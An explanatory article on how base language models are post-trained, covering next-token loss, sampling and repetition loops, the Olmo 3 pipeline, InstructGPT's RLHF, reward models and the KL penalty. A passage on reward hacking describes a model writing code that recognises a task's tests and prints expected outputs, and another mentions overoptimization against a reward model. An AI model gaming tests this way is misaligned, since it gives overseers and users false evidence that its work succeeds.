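# Fine-tuning base language models: whether the training that makes them useful also makes them safe

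## What is a base language model, and what is done to it after pretraining?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. To make an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model can continue almost any text, often very well, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers train it to do these things in post-training, a shorter series of stages also called fine-tuning.

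Developers rely on post-training to make models both useful and safe. It is harder than it looks to tell whether these are one job or two, partly because people use the word "alignment" for both.

### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes how the model processes a prompt. The network has several dozen layers, and each layer computes an internal state for every position in the token sequence. The state at one position can depend on earlier positions but not on later ones. To predict the next token, the network turns the last position's state after the final layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then converts these scores into probabilities.

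Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that whatever token really came next in the document gets a high probability. The quantity it pushes down is the average, over all positions, of

−log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

The loss at each position is 0.69 if the model gave the real next token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The loss doesn't depend on whether the document is true or would help anyone, so where people usually write a wrong answer, a model lowers its loss by predicting that answer.

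A program produces text by sampling, which means picking one token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the sequence and running the network again. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A "temperature" setting below 1 shifts probability toward the likelier tokens, so at 0.6 the probabilities become roughly 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04. A "top-p" setting of 0.95 then keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least 95%, which removes the third token. With both set to 1, the program samples from the model's unmodified probabilities.

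Whatever the sampling method, a base model produces likely text, which is only sometimes a good answer. On a web page, for example, a question may well be followed by another question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". They therefore called the language modelling objective misaligned.

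### From base model to assistant

OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose the data and techniques behind their models, so the best place to see a whole training pipeline is an open project. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a good example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented each stage in detail in *Olmo 3*. The order of stages is still current, since the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists checkpoints (saved copies of a model) for the same sequence. The Abu Dhabi institute IFM released a newer family with open data and code, K2 Horizon, in September 2026. Its biggest model has 375 billion parameters, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, while the biggest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion.

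Four training stages matter most here. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text. Instruction tuning trains it to imitate good responses to requests. Preference training makes the better of two responses to the same request more likely relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to attempts that pass an automatic check.

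Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Think 32B, a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on the following material. Midtraining and long-context extension are late parts of pretraining.

| Stage | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | High-quality text, with maths, code, question-answering and instruction data | Two runs of 100 billion tokens, merged |
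| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | 100 billion tokens |
| Instruction tuning | Requests with written-out reasoning and an answer | About 2.25 million examples |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse responses | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems with an automatic check or a judge | About 105,000 prompts |

Post-training accounted for about nine of the roughly 56 days this took, but the proportions can change. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, updated in December 2025, describes a further 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 processors, which produced Olmo 3.1 Think. Some models also skip stages. The research variant RL-Zero, for example, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

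Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and examples of written-out reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. So "base model" no longer means a model trained only on raw documents. Comparing a recent base model with its finished assistant means comparing two models trained on assistant-like text, though the assistant has trained on much more of it.

Preference training has changed even more since its early days. InstructGPT used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors as labellers. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly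 on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. They also built the pairs for the Think models without human judgments, taking the preferred response from Qwen 3 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family, on the assumption that the larger model would generally reason better. Earlier work, they write, treated preference training mainly as a way to align models with human values, whereas they wanted it to improve reasoning.

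In the final stage, the model writes several responses to each prompt and a program called a verifier scores them. For maths, the verifier compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs the code against a set of tests. For requests with precise constraints, it checks that the response meets all of them. Training then compares each response's reward with the average for its group. If two attempts out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so training pushes towards each correct attempt with a weight of 0.75 and away from each wrong one with a weight of 0.25. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the model can't learn from that group, so the team drops it. General conversation has no such check, so another language model grades those responses between 0 and 1, and the "verifiable" in the stage's name does not apply to them.

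Instruction tuning and preference training in this pipeline both include safety prompts, such as harmful requests, some of them disguised. These prompts make up about 86,000 of the 2.25 million instruction tuning examples (just under 4%) and about 6% of the preference pairs. The reinforcement learning data covers maths, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category.

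In all of these stages after pretraining, the training signal only approximates what developers want. Tests are used to judge whether a program works, and a judge's grade is used to measure whether a reply is good. A model can therefore earn reward in a way the reward's designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. For example, if a coding problem comes with ten tests, a model can write a program that recognises the ten inputs and prints the expected outputs. The program passes every test but fails on other inputs. Ouyang and colleagues include this problem in a list of ways that language models can be misaligned, under the older description "gaming misspecified objectives".

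### Capability, helpfulness and harmlessness

Capability means what a model can do under the best prompting or training, whether or not it does it by default. For example, Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3, the model from which they made InstructGPT, could summarise code and answer questions about it, but needed more careful prompting than InstructGPT did. A user who typed a plain request and got nonsense would have underestimated what GPT-3 could do. Elicitation means getting a model to show by default a capability it already has.

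Helpfulness means doing a good job of what the user asks for. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early paper from Anthropic, says a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, wastes no words and asks for information it lacks. Ideally, it also redirects misguided requests. For example, if someone wants to build a website in assembly language, a very low-level programming language, it might suggest another approach.

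A harmless assistant avoids causing harm, even when the user asks for it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a request for help building a bomb, which the assistant should politely refuse. It should also recognise disguised versions of the request, if it can. They concede that what counts as harmful varies between people and cultures, and they leave the people who deploy an assistant responsible for how they define harm.

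### Two senses of "aligned"

In the first sense, an aligned model does what its user intends, which is how Ouyang and colleagues describe their aim. Alignment in this sense is not quite the same as capability, because a model can try to do the right thing and fail. Askell and colleagues point out in a footnote that an agent that fully shares another's desires can still act against them because it has a mistaken belief or lacks the ability to fulfill them. But alignment in this sense overlaps with usefulness almost by definition. If someone asks for a one-page summary and gets a good one, the model is aligned and useful for the same reason. Finding that a model became more useful to its users after being trained to follow their intentions would therefore be close to a tautology.

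The second sense comes from Askell and colleagues, who call an AI aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". To be honest in this sense, a model must give accurate information and be calibrated, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It must also be honest with users about its own abilities.

Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can conflict. Askell and colleagues distinguish conflicts that concern one person from those that involve several. An example of the first kind is an honest reply that would hurt the feelings of the person who asked. They think such conflicts may turn out to be superficial, because if helping people means serving their best interests, and being harmed is never in their best interest, then helpfulness and harmlessness are the same condition. This argument depends heavily on defining helpfulness more broadly than doing well what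 the user asks for. In the second kind, such as when a user wants a bomb that would endanger the neighbours, no redefinition lets a single reply serve everyone, so the assistant has to be unaligned with somebody.

The two papers' definitions overlap. Ouyang and colleagues borrow the terms "helpful, honest and harmless" and fit them into their own definition by counting truthfulness and the avoidance of harm among a user's "implicit" intentions. This is reasonable for most users, since people who ask for a summary don't want slurs or made-up claims in it and shouldn't have to say so. It stops working when a user intends harm, because the model can't both follow that intention and avoid harm. Ouyang and colleagues also say that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values.

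### Three claims in one

One attractive idea about post-training is that alignment is a continuation of capability training. On this view, pretraining gives the model its raw ability, the later stages make that ability usable, and making the model safe is more of the same work. The idea combines three claims that could be true or false separately.

The methods claim is that developers align models with the same procedures they use to make them more capable: imitation of good examples, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning. The claim would be wrong if safety turned out to need techniques that capability training doesn't use. Even if it is right, these procedures don't guarantee a safe model, because a procedure that strengthens whatever earns reward can strengthen refusals or the writing of malicious software, depending on what the people using it reward.

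The usefulness claim is that alignment training makes models more useful. The opposing worry is an alignment tax, a loss of capability caused by the training. The usefulness claim depends heavily on what "aligned" means. If it means doing what the user intends, the claim is nearly true by definition, and the only real question is whether the training makes something else worse. If it also includes harmlessness, the claim could be false, because a model that refuses a request doesn't give the user what they asked for.

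The safety claim is that training a model to perform well on the tasks people give it also makes it harmless, honest and inclined to stay within the limits people set for it, with little or no need for separate safety training (post-training aimed at those qualities rather than task performance). The claim would be false if a model trained only for task performance helped someone build a bomb as readily as it helped them summarize a document.

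## Why does a base model ramble, repeat itself or ignore the question?

People call base models incoherent for two different reasons. Sometimes the model writes fluent text that doesn't answer the question, because another kind of document was a more likely continuation of the prompt. At other times the text drifts into nonsense, keeps repeating a phrase or runs past the point where it should end. A better prompt often fixes the first problem, but nonsense and repetition depend much more on how the program picks tokens from the model's probabilities.

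### Fluent text that isn't an answer

Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, about a child who wants to learn all about the games of the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant era, and a schoolchild whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. InstructGPT began a story about a lost, exhausted frog that needed a time machine.

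GPT-3's French was fine, and its output was a reasonable guess at how a document would continue. A bare instruction to write a story could easily come from a list of writing exercises, where the next line is another exercise. A plain question can likewise lead the model to produce another question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a base model that continues a question about the capital of France with one about the capital of Italy.

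The program samples its output, so the result varies from run to run. Ouyang and colleagues also showed GPT-3 a short piece of code and asked what the list named C was for. In the run they print, GPT-3 turned the question into a multiple-choice test, with options A to D and no answer. They report that it answers this question about half the time. A good predictor of documents should do this if half the documents containing the question go on to answer it. They didn't pick among the outputs, but they chose the prompts to show a contrast with InstructGPT and added no text to steer GPT-3 towards answering, so we can see from these examples how a base model fails, but not how often it does.

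*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual patterns: a base model may repeat the question, add further questions, supply background, or give a rambling or unhelpful answer.

A base model can still connect a request with its answer. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compared the probability a model gives to the right response with the probability it gives to a good response to some other instruction. The base version of Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, gave the right response the higher probability 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. But both probabilities can be tiny, in which case the model will almost never write either response.

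### Nonsense from improbable tokens

The way a model's tokens are picked can also make its text go wrong. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) studied this in GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model with under a billion parameters. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens from the openings of web documents and compared several ways of picking the tokens.

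Sampling from the unmodified probabilities produced text that soon stopped making sense. A news item about unicorns in the Andes included "Bolivian Cavalleros" and the line "Lunch, marge", and one about stranded whales mentioned what seemed to be a bird called the umidauda. Holtzman and colleagues blame what they call the unreliable tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that make little sense in a given place. The formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives any token exactly zero, so each of these tokens gets a tiny probability, and their combined probability is too high.

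Even a small chance of a bad token at each step can spoil most texts. Suppose every token has an independent 2% chance of coming from the tail of the distribution and derailing the passage. About 98% of 200-token passages would then contain at least one such token (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). If the chance fell to 0.1% per token, only 18% of those passages would contain one, but 95% of 3,000-token texts still would. Real draws aren't independent, because a strange token becomes part of the context for everything after it, and the model is then continuing a document that already contains nonsense.

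Lowering the temperature reduces the tail's total probability. The program divides every token's score by the temperature before converting scores into probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling them to total 1. For example, three sensible tokens might have probabilities of 58%, 29% and 11%, with 20,000 tail tokens sharing the remaining 2% equally. At a temperature of 0.7, the tail's share drops from 2% to about 0.008%, and fewer than 2% of 200-token passages would contain a tail token. The text also becomes more predictable, because the most likely token rises from 58% to 68% while the third falls from 11% to 6%.

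Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as "nucleus sampling", keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least a set threshold, and discards the rest. In the same example, a threshold of 0.95 keeps the three sensible tokens and discards all 20,000 others. The program then divides the three probabilities by their total, 0.98, which keeps their proportions and brings them to about 0.59, 0.30 and 0.11. Where hundreds of tokens would make sense, the set grows to include them. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a theoretical reason why such a crude rule works. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, they proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero chance of coming next in real text.

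### Repetition loops

Always choosing the most likely token avoids the improbable ones that can cause nonsense, but Holtzman and colleagues found that it produced by far the most repetition. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the model finds a text. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

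| How the program picked tokens | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest token | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| From the 40 likeliest, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Unmodified probabilities | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Human text, for comparison | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Human text is far less predictable than a model's most probable continuation. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, searching more thoroughly for the most probable text would only make the output duller.

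Each time a phrase recurs, the model also gives it a higher probability of recurring again. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even random ones. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, show how top-p sampling can then prevent the model from leaving the loop. Take a ten-token phrase in which the model gives each next token a probability of 0.92. With unmodified probabilities, the chance of another complete copy is 0.92¹⁰, or 43%, so the loop should end soon. With top-p at 0.9, a token at 0.92 reaches the threshold by itself, so the program discards every alternative and the next copy is certain.

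Chen and Wang tested this on eleven models by repeating sentences and other snippets up to 200 times in the input and measuring the models' output probabilities. With top-p set to 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the snippets, depending on the model, left no possible continuation except more repetition during the last ten repetitions. This happened with none of the snippets when the probabilities were unmodified. Top-p sampling, which is used to prevent nonsense, can therefore make a loop permanent.

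A low temperature can make a model loop even when it doesn't rule out any possible next token. Chen and Wang asked Llama 3.1 8B for structured text such as tables and lists, with the temperature at 0.6 and no top-p cut-off. In 40 of 360 attempts, the model looped until it hit the 3,000-token limit, compared with none at a temperature of 1.

All eleven models were instruction-tuned, so looping isn't limited to base models. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), looping became less severe as models grew and instruction data improved, then returned with models that write out long chains of reasoning. These models' training examples contain a lot of backtracking and reflection, which creates many points where a loop can start.

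Researchers haven't settled what causes loops. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two families of explanation, one based on repetition in the training text and the other on copying circuits that form in the network. Both could be right, since what the network learns to copy depends on its training text. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reports that several mechanisms can produce the same looping behaviour, and that they interact as the model generates text.

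### No good place to stop

A base model is also unlikely to stop after an answer. Developers usually mark the end of each pretraining document with a special token, so the model learns to predict that token where documents end. Few web pages end right after answering one question. Without a limit on length, the model can follow a correct answer with another question, a comment section or the same text repeated over and over.

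Hewitt and colleagues tested how much three simple handwritten rules could improve the responses of the base model Llama-2-7B without changing its parameters. The rules adjusted the model's probabilities by gradually raising the probability of ending the response, penalising tokens that had already appeared, and shifting the probabilities of 15 tokens, such as "I" and "should", by fixed amounts. Another language model compared the responses with those of an instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. The rules raised the base model's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%.

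That is still well short of the tuned model, but it's a large improvement for rules that don't depend on what the user asked. Part of the improvement may come from the test conditions, because Hewitt and colleagues always chose the most likely token, the method that produces the most loops in the table above.

### What a few examples recover

Lin and colleagues tested prompting alone on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 graded the responses to 800 ordinary requests, and ChatGPT graded the safety of the responses to 200 malicious or adversarial ones, both from 1 to 5. The simplest prompt put the request in a bare template. A second kind added a few plain examples of requests and answers. The most elaborate used three carefully styled examples and a general description of how an assistant should behave, about 1,000 tokens in all. The table gives the scores for Llama-2-7B.

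| Version and prompt | Clarity | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, bare template | 3.83 | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Base, plain examples | 4.33 | 3.32 | 1.97 |
| Base, styled examples and description | 4.81 | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Tuned with RLHF | 4.83 | 4.10 | 5.00 |

A model that scores 4.81 out of 5 for clarity is coherent in the ordinary sense, and these results suggest that much of the ability to answer existed before tuning. The larger Llama-2-70B did even better. With the styled examples, its base version scored 4.72 for helpfulness, while the version tuned with RLHF scored 4.50.

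These scores may be a little too high. Lin and colleagues modelled their examples on the style of ChatGPT and similar assistants, with an engaging opening, a numbered list and a closing summary, and then used OpenAI's models as graders, which may have scored answers higher for the style alone. Human comparisons agreed with the automatic ones 87.8% of the time, which gives some support to the scores, but people can favour a style too. Lin and colleagues also accept that coding, maths and interactive tasks may still need tuning.

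The safety scores follow a different pattern from those in the other two columns. Plain examples made the base model much clearer but did very little to make it safer, leaving its safety score below 2. The big jump in safety came with a prompt that described an assistant able to refuse and included an example of a safe answer, a careful reply to someone who asked how to torture a friend.

### Why newer base models answer more readily

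Some recent base models answer questions without being shown any examples. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 maths questions to six base models and had another model judge whether each response was an answer or a continuation. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered 100% of the time when the prompt contained only the question. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, but it answered more often when the prompt presented the question as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also describes the Qwen2.5 base models as strong at following instructions.

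How well a prompt works depends on the documents that the model trained on. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five maths benchmarks when given only the question, but 0.0% with the conversation template that helped DeepSeek's model. This is probably because Qwen2.5-Math trained on a great many answers. Its pretraining data included question-and-answer data from chat models, and Liu and colleagues hypothesise that its developers joined each question directly to its answer, which would explain why the model did better without a template.

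Developers sometimes add such text to pretraining data on purpose, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3, and Hewitt and colleagues write that the practice is becoming common. It also gets in by accident, because people post their conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants online, where other companies' web crawlers collect them. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' outputs, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of them. It is hard to tell how much each route contributes when developers don't publish their data. In both cases, the training objective is the same as it was for GPT-3, but an answer has become a more likely continuation of the document.

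### Base models as coding agents

Answering one question is a fairly easy test of coherence. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) set a much harder one in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*. They had base models work as agents, meaning that a program runs the commands a model writes and feeds back the results. Their main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, 500 real problems in software projects that a model has to fix by editing the code.

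The researchers wrote each session as a log of thoughts, commands and results, rather than as a chat, and had the base model continue it for up to 30 steps. Each log opened with the first three steps of an attempt by an instruction-tuned model, and the researchers checked that these steps didn't give away the solution. If the base model submitted its work without having edited anything, or kept repeating an action, the program gave it one hint. A second lapse of the same kind ended the run.

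Using SWE-agent, a standard agent program, the six base models fixed between 7% and 38% of the problems per attempt. The fixes are public, so some may have been in the pretraining data, but the models still had to work through the files and make the edits. The format of the log strongly affected the results. On a sample of 100 problems, Qwen3.5-35B fixed 33% when the log used ordinary headings and put tags around the commands, but only 4% when the whole log was in JSON, a rigid data format. When Qin and colleagues left out the three opening steps, it fixed 24%.

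They also followed one of their own models through pretraining, which gives more direct evidence of what assistant-like text contributes. After a stage that added question-and-answer and instruction data, the share of valid tool calls rose from 80% to 97%, but the model fixed only 10% of the problems. After the next stage, which added logs of agents at work, it fixed 27%. That stage also trained the model on longer texts, so the logs may not account for the whole increase.

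For two model families, Qin and colleagues compared the base version with the post-trained one. MiMo-V2.5 comes from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

| Share of attempts | Qwen3.5-35B base | Post-trained | MiMo-V2.5 base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the problem | 34% | 49% | 38% | 74% |
| Made a valid edit | 70% | 79% | 62% | 96% |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 32% | 64% | 28% | 57% |
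| Explicitly submitted the work | 21% | 52% | 27% | 89% |
| Ended with no change to the code | 23% | 13% | 35% | 2% |

Both base models could usually edit code, and both ran tests in more than three-quarters of their attempts. They were much worse at recovering from a failed test and at finishing. The post-trained versions worked in SWE-agent's normal chat format, without the log or its opening steps, so the table can't show how much of each difference comes from post-training.

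The base models also failed in different ways. Qwen3.5-35B changed the code readily but often wrongly. In a sample of 300 attempts, 44% of its non-empty fixes were correct, compared with 63% for MiMo-V2.5. MiMo-V2.5 more often kept exploring the files without making a change, and 8% of its attempts ended because it repeated actions, compared with 3% for Qwen3.5-35B.

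## How do instruction tuning and human feedback change the model?

A good prompt can get useful work out of a base model, but someone has to supply it every time. Post-training instead changes the model's parameters so that a useful response becomes a likely continuation of a plain request. The classic example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022. They published their formulas and how much data and compute they used. Methods have changed a lot since then, but the later ones are easiest to understand as changes to theirs.

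They trained GPT-3 in three steps, each with its own set of prompts.

| Step | Prompts | What the labellers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | About 13,000 | A written response to each prompt |
| Training the reward model | 33,000 | A ranking of several responses to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | Nothing, because the reward model scored the responses |

Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT. The labellers had to write the first prompts because people using GPT-3 rarely typed plain instructions.

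### Imitating demonstrations

In the first step, a labeller writes a good response and training makes the model more likely to produce it. The loss for one demonstration is

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the labeller's response, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The Σ sums the terms for all the tokens in the response.

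Instruction tuning applies the pretraining loss to different text. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) groups it with pretraining because both fit the model to a fixed set of outside text, while reinforcement learning uses text that the model generates itself.

Given the request for a story about a frog, GPT-3 produced more writing exercises. If a labeller writes a story instead, the model at first gives the story's opening a low probability, so the loss is high and training makes the story more likely. After training on thousands of varied demonstrations, the model is more likely to respond to requests in general, including kinds that the labellers hardly covered. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, yet the finished model could often follow instructions in other languages.

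The supervised model went through the demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't trained on, but further passes still improved its responses, as measured by human ratings and reward model scores. How well a model predicts a labeller's exact words is therefore a rather poor measure of how good its responses are.

The choice of requests also mattered more than the number of examples. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned other copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred the FLAN model's responses to those of the model trained on 13,000 demonstration prompts only 30% of the time, and the T0 model's only 27%. The public collections lean towards tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two kinds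 of task made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

### Predicting which response people prefer

Judging responses is often easier than writing a good one. In the second step, a labeller ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A single ranking of nine responses can provide 36 comparisons, one for each pair.

The reward model started as a supervised model, with its final layer replaced so that it produced a single number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. Its loss for one pair is

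−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, y_w is the response that the labeller preferred, and y_l is the other one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the gap between the rewards into a probability that a person would prefer the first response. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. If the reward model puts the preferred response ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31, and if it puts it behind by 1, the loss is 1.31. Ouyang and colleagues averaged this loss over all the pairs in a ranking.

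Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. The team shifted the rewards so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some labellers' rankings predicted 72% of those labellers' choices and 70% of other labellers' choices. Much higher accuracy probably wasn't possible, given how often labellers disagreed.

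A reward model also learns the side effects of the labellers' instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to reward responses that admit uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

### Training against the reward model

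In the third step, the model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. It aims to maximise the average, over prompts and the model's own responses, of

r(x, y) − β log [p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)]

Here p_new(y | x) is the probability the model in training gives the whole response, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The supervised model from the first step, whose parameters stay fixed, provides p_old(y | x). The logarithm is positive if the response has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely.

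The average of the logarithm over the new model's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by β, a number the developers choose. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started, which limits how far it can move to increase its reward.

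The penalty is useful because a reward model is most reliable on text like its training data. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit overoptimization, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. InstructGPT's full objective also includes a term for predicting pretraining text, which reduced the drop in performance that the training caused on some standard benchmarks. The team optimized this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model.

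### How much InstructGPT improved

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included a few examples, the figure fell to 71%, so prompting recovered less than half of the difference. Labellers also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They were judging responses to requests, so their preference doesn't show that the smaller model knew more. If asked for a story, a small model that writes it will usually be preferred to a large one that suggests more stories to write.

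The test may have favoured InstructGPT, because the prompts came from people using earlier versions of it. But the results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and when the judges were labellers who had produced none of the training data.

InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time, compared with 41%) on tasks such as summarising, where the response should contain only information from the input. The labellers had been asked to consider truthfulness, so they were partly rewarding this. The improvement in toxicity was smaller and depended on how the prompt was worded.

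All this took very little computing compared with pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is 10¹⁵ calculations per second for a day), while instruction tuning took 4.9 and training the final model with reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6% as much as pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model.

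These results support the usefulness claim if "aligned" means doing what the user intends. They provide less evidence about alignment that includes harmlessness, because Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness over harmlessness in the training data whenever the two conflicted.

### The best trade-off between reward and penalty

The reinforcement learning objective has an exact solution. For any prompt, the best new probabilities are

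p_new(y) = p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where exp(r(y)/β) is e raised to the power r(y)/β. Z is the sum of p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities total 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a full derivation, which takes only a few lines.

Call the right-hand side q(y). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

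r(y) = β log q(y) − β log p_old(y) + β log Z

Substitute this for the reward in the objective, and the p_old terms cancel. What remains is

β log Z − β × (the average of log [p_new(y)/q(y)])

Training can't change the first term, because Z depends only on the old probabilities, the rewards and β. The average in the second term is the KL divergence between p_new and q, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The objective is therefore highest when p_new equals q. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for the whole sequence of steps an agent takes.

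Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | Reward | Old probability | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.91 |

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the three old probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. These add up to 1.75, so dividing each by 1.75 gives the new probabilities. C, the best response, is still the least likely because its old probability was so low. At β = 0.25, each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by 55 instead of 2.72, and C becomes the most likely response.

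At β = 1, the formula's probabilities do better than the obvious alternatives. They yield an average reward of 0.81 with a penalty of 0.25, for a total of 0.56. Leaving the model unchanged yields an average reward of 0.35 with no penalty. Always giving response C yields a reward of 2 but a penalty of 3.00, for a total of −1.00.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs. The old model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and β sets how strongly the evidence counts. The paper also shows that without the penalty, the optimal model puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward, or shares it among responses that tie. This is true even if the reward perfectly matches what people want, so the model could end up giving the same poem to everyone who asks for one.

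Actual training only approximates the formula. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account doesn't explain a regularity in Anthropic's experiments, where reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The penalty may also matter less than the formula suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), using it often makes little practical difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point.

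### Why rare responses stay rare

The formula only multiplies old probabilities, so a response that starts at zero stays at zero whatever its reward. A response that starts close to zero gains little. With β = 0.25, response C became about 18 times more likely. A fourth response with the same reward and an old probability of one in a billion would have ended up at about 18 in a billion.

In practice, such a response would probably not improve even that much. The training program can't score every possible response, so it samples a few and adjusts the model according to their rewards. Suppose a model solves a maths problem in one attempt out of 1,000, and the program samples eight attempts at a time. More than 99% of these groups contain no correct attempt, so all eight earn zero and there is nothing to reinforce. It would take 125 groups on average to produce one correct attempt. If the success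 rate were one in a million, it would take 125,000, which is more than the number of prompts in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data.

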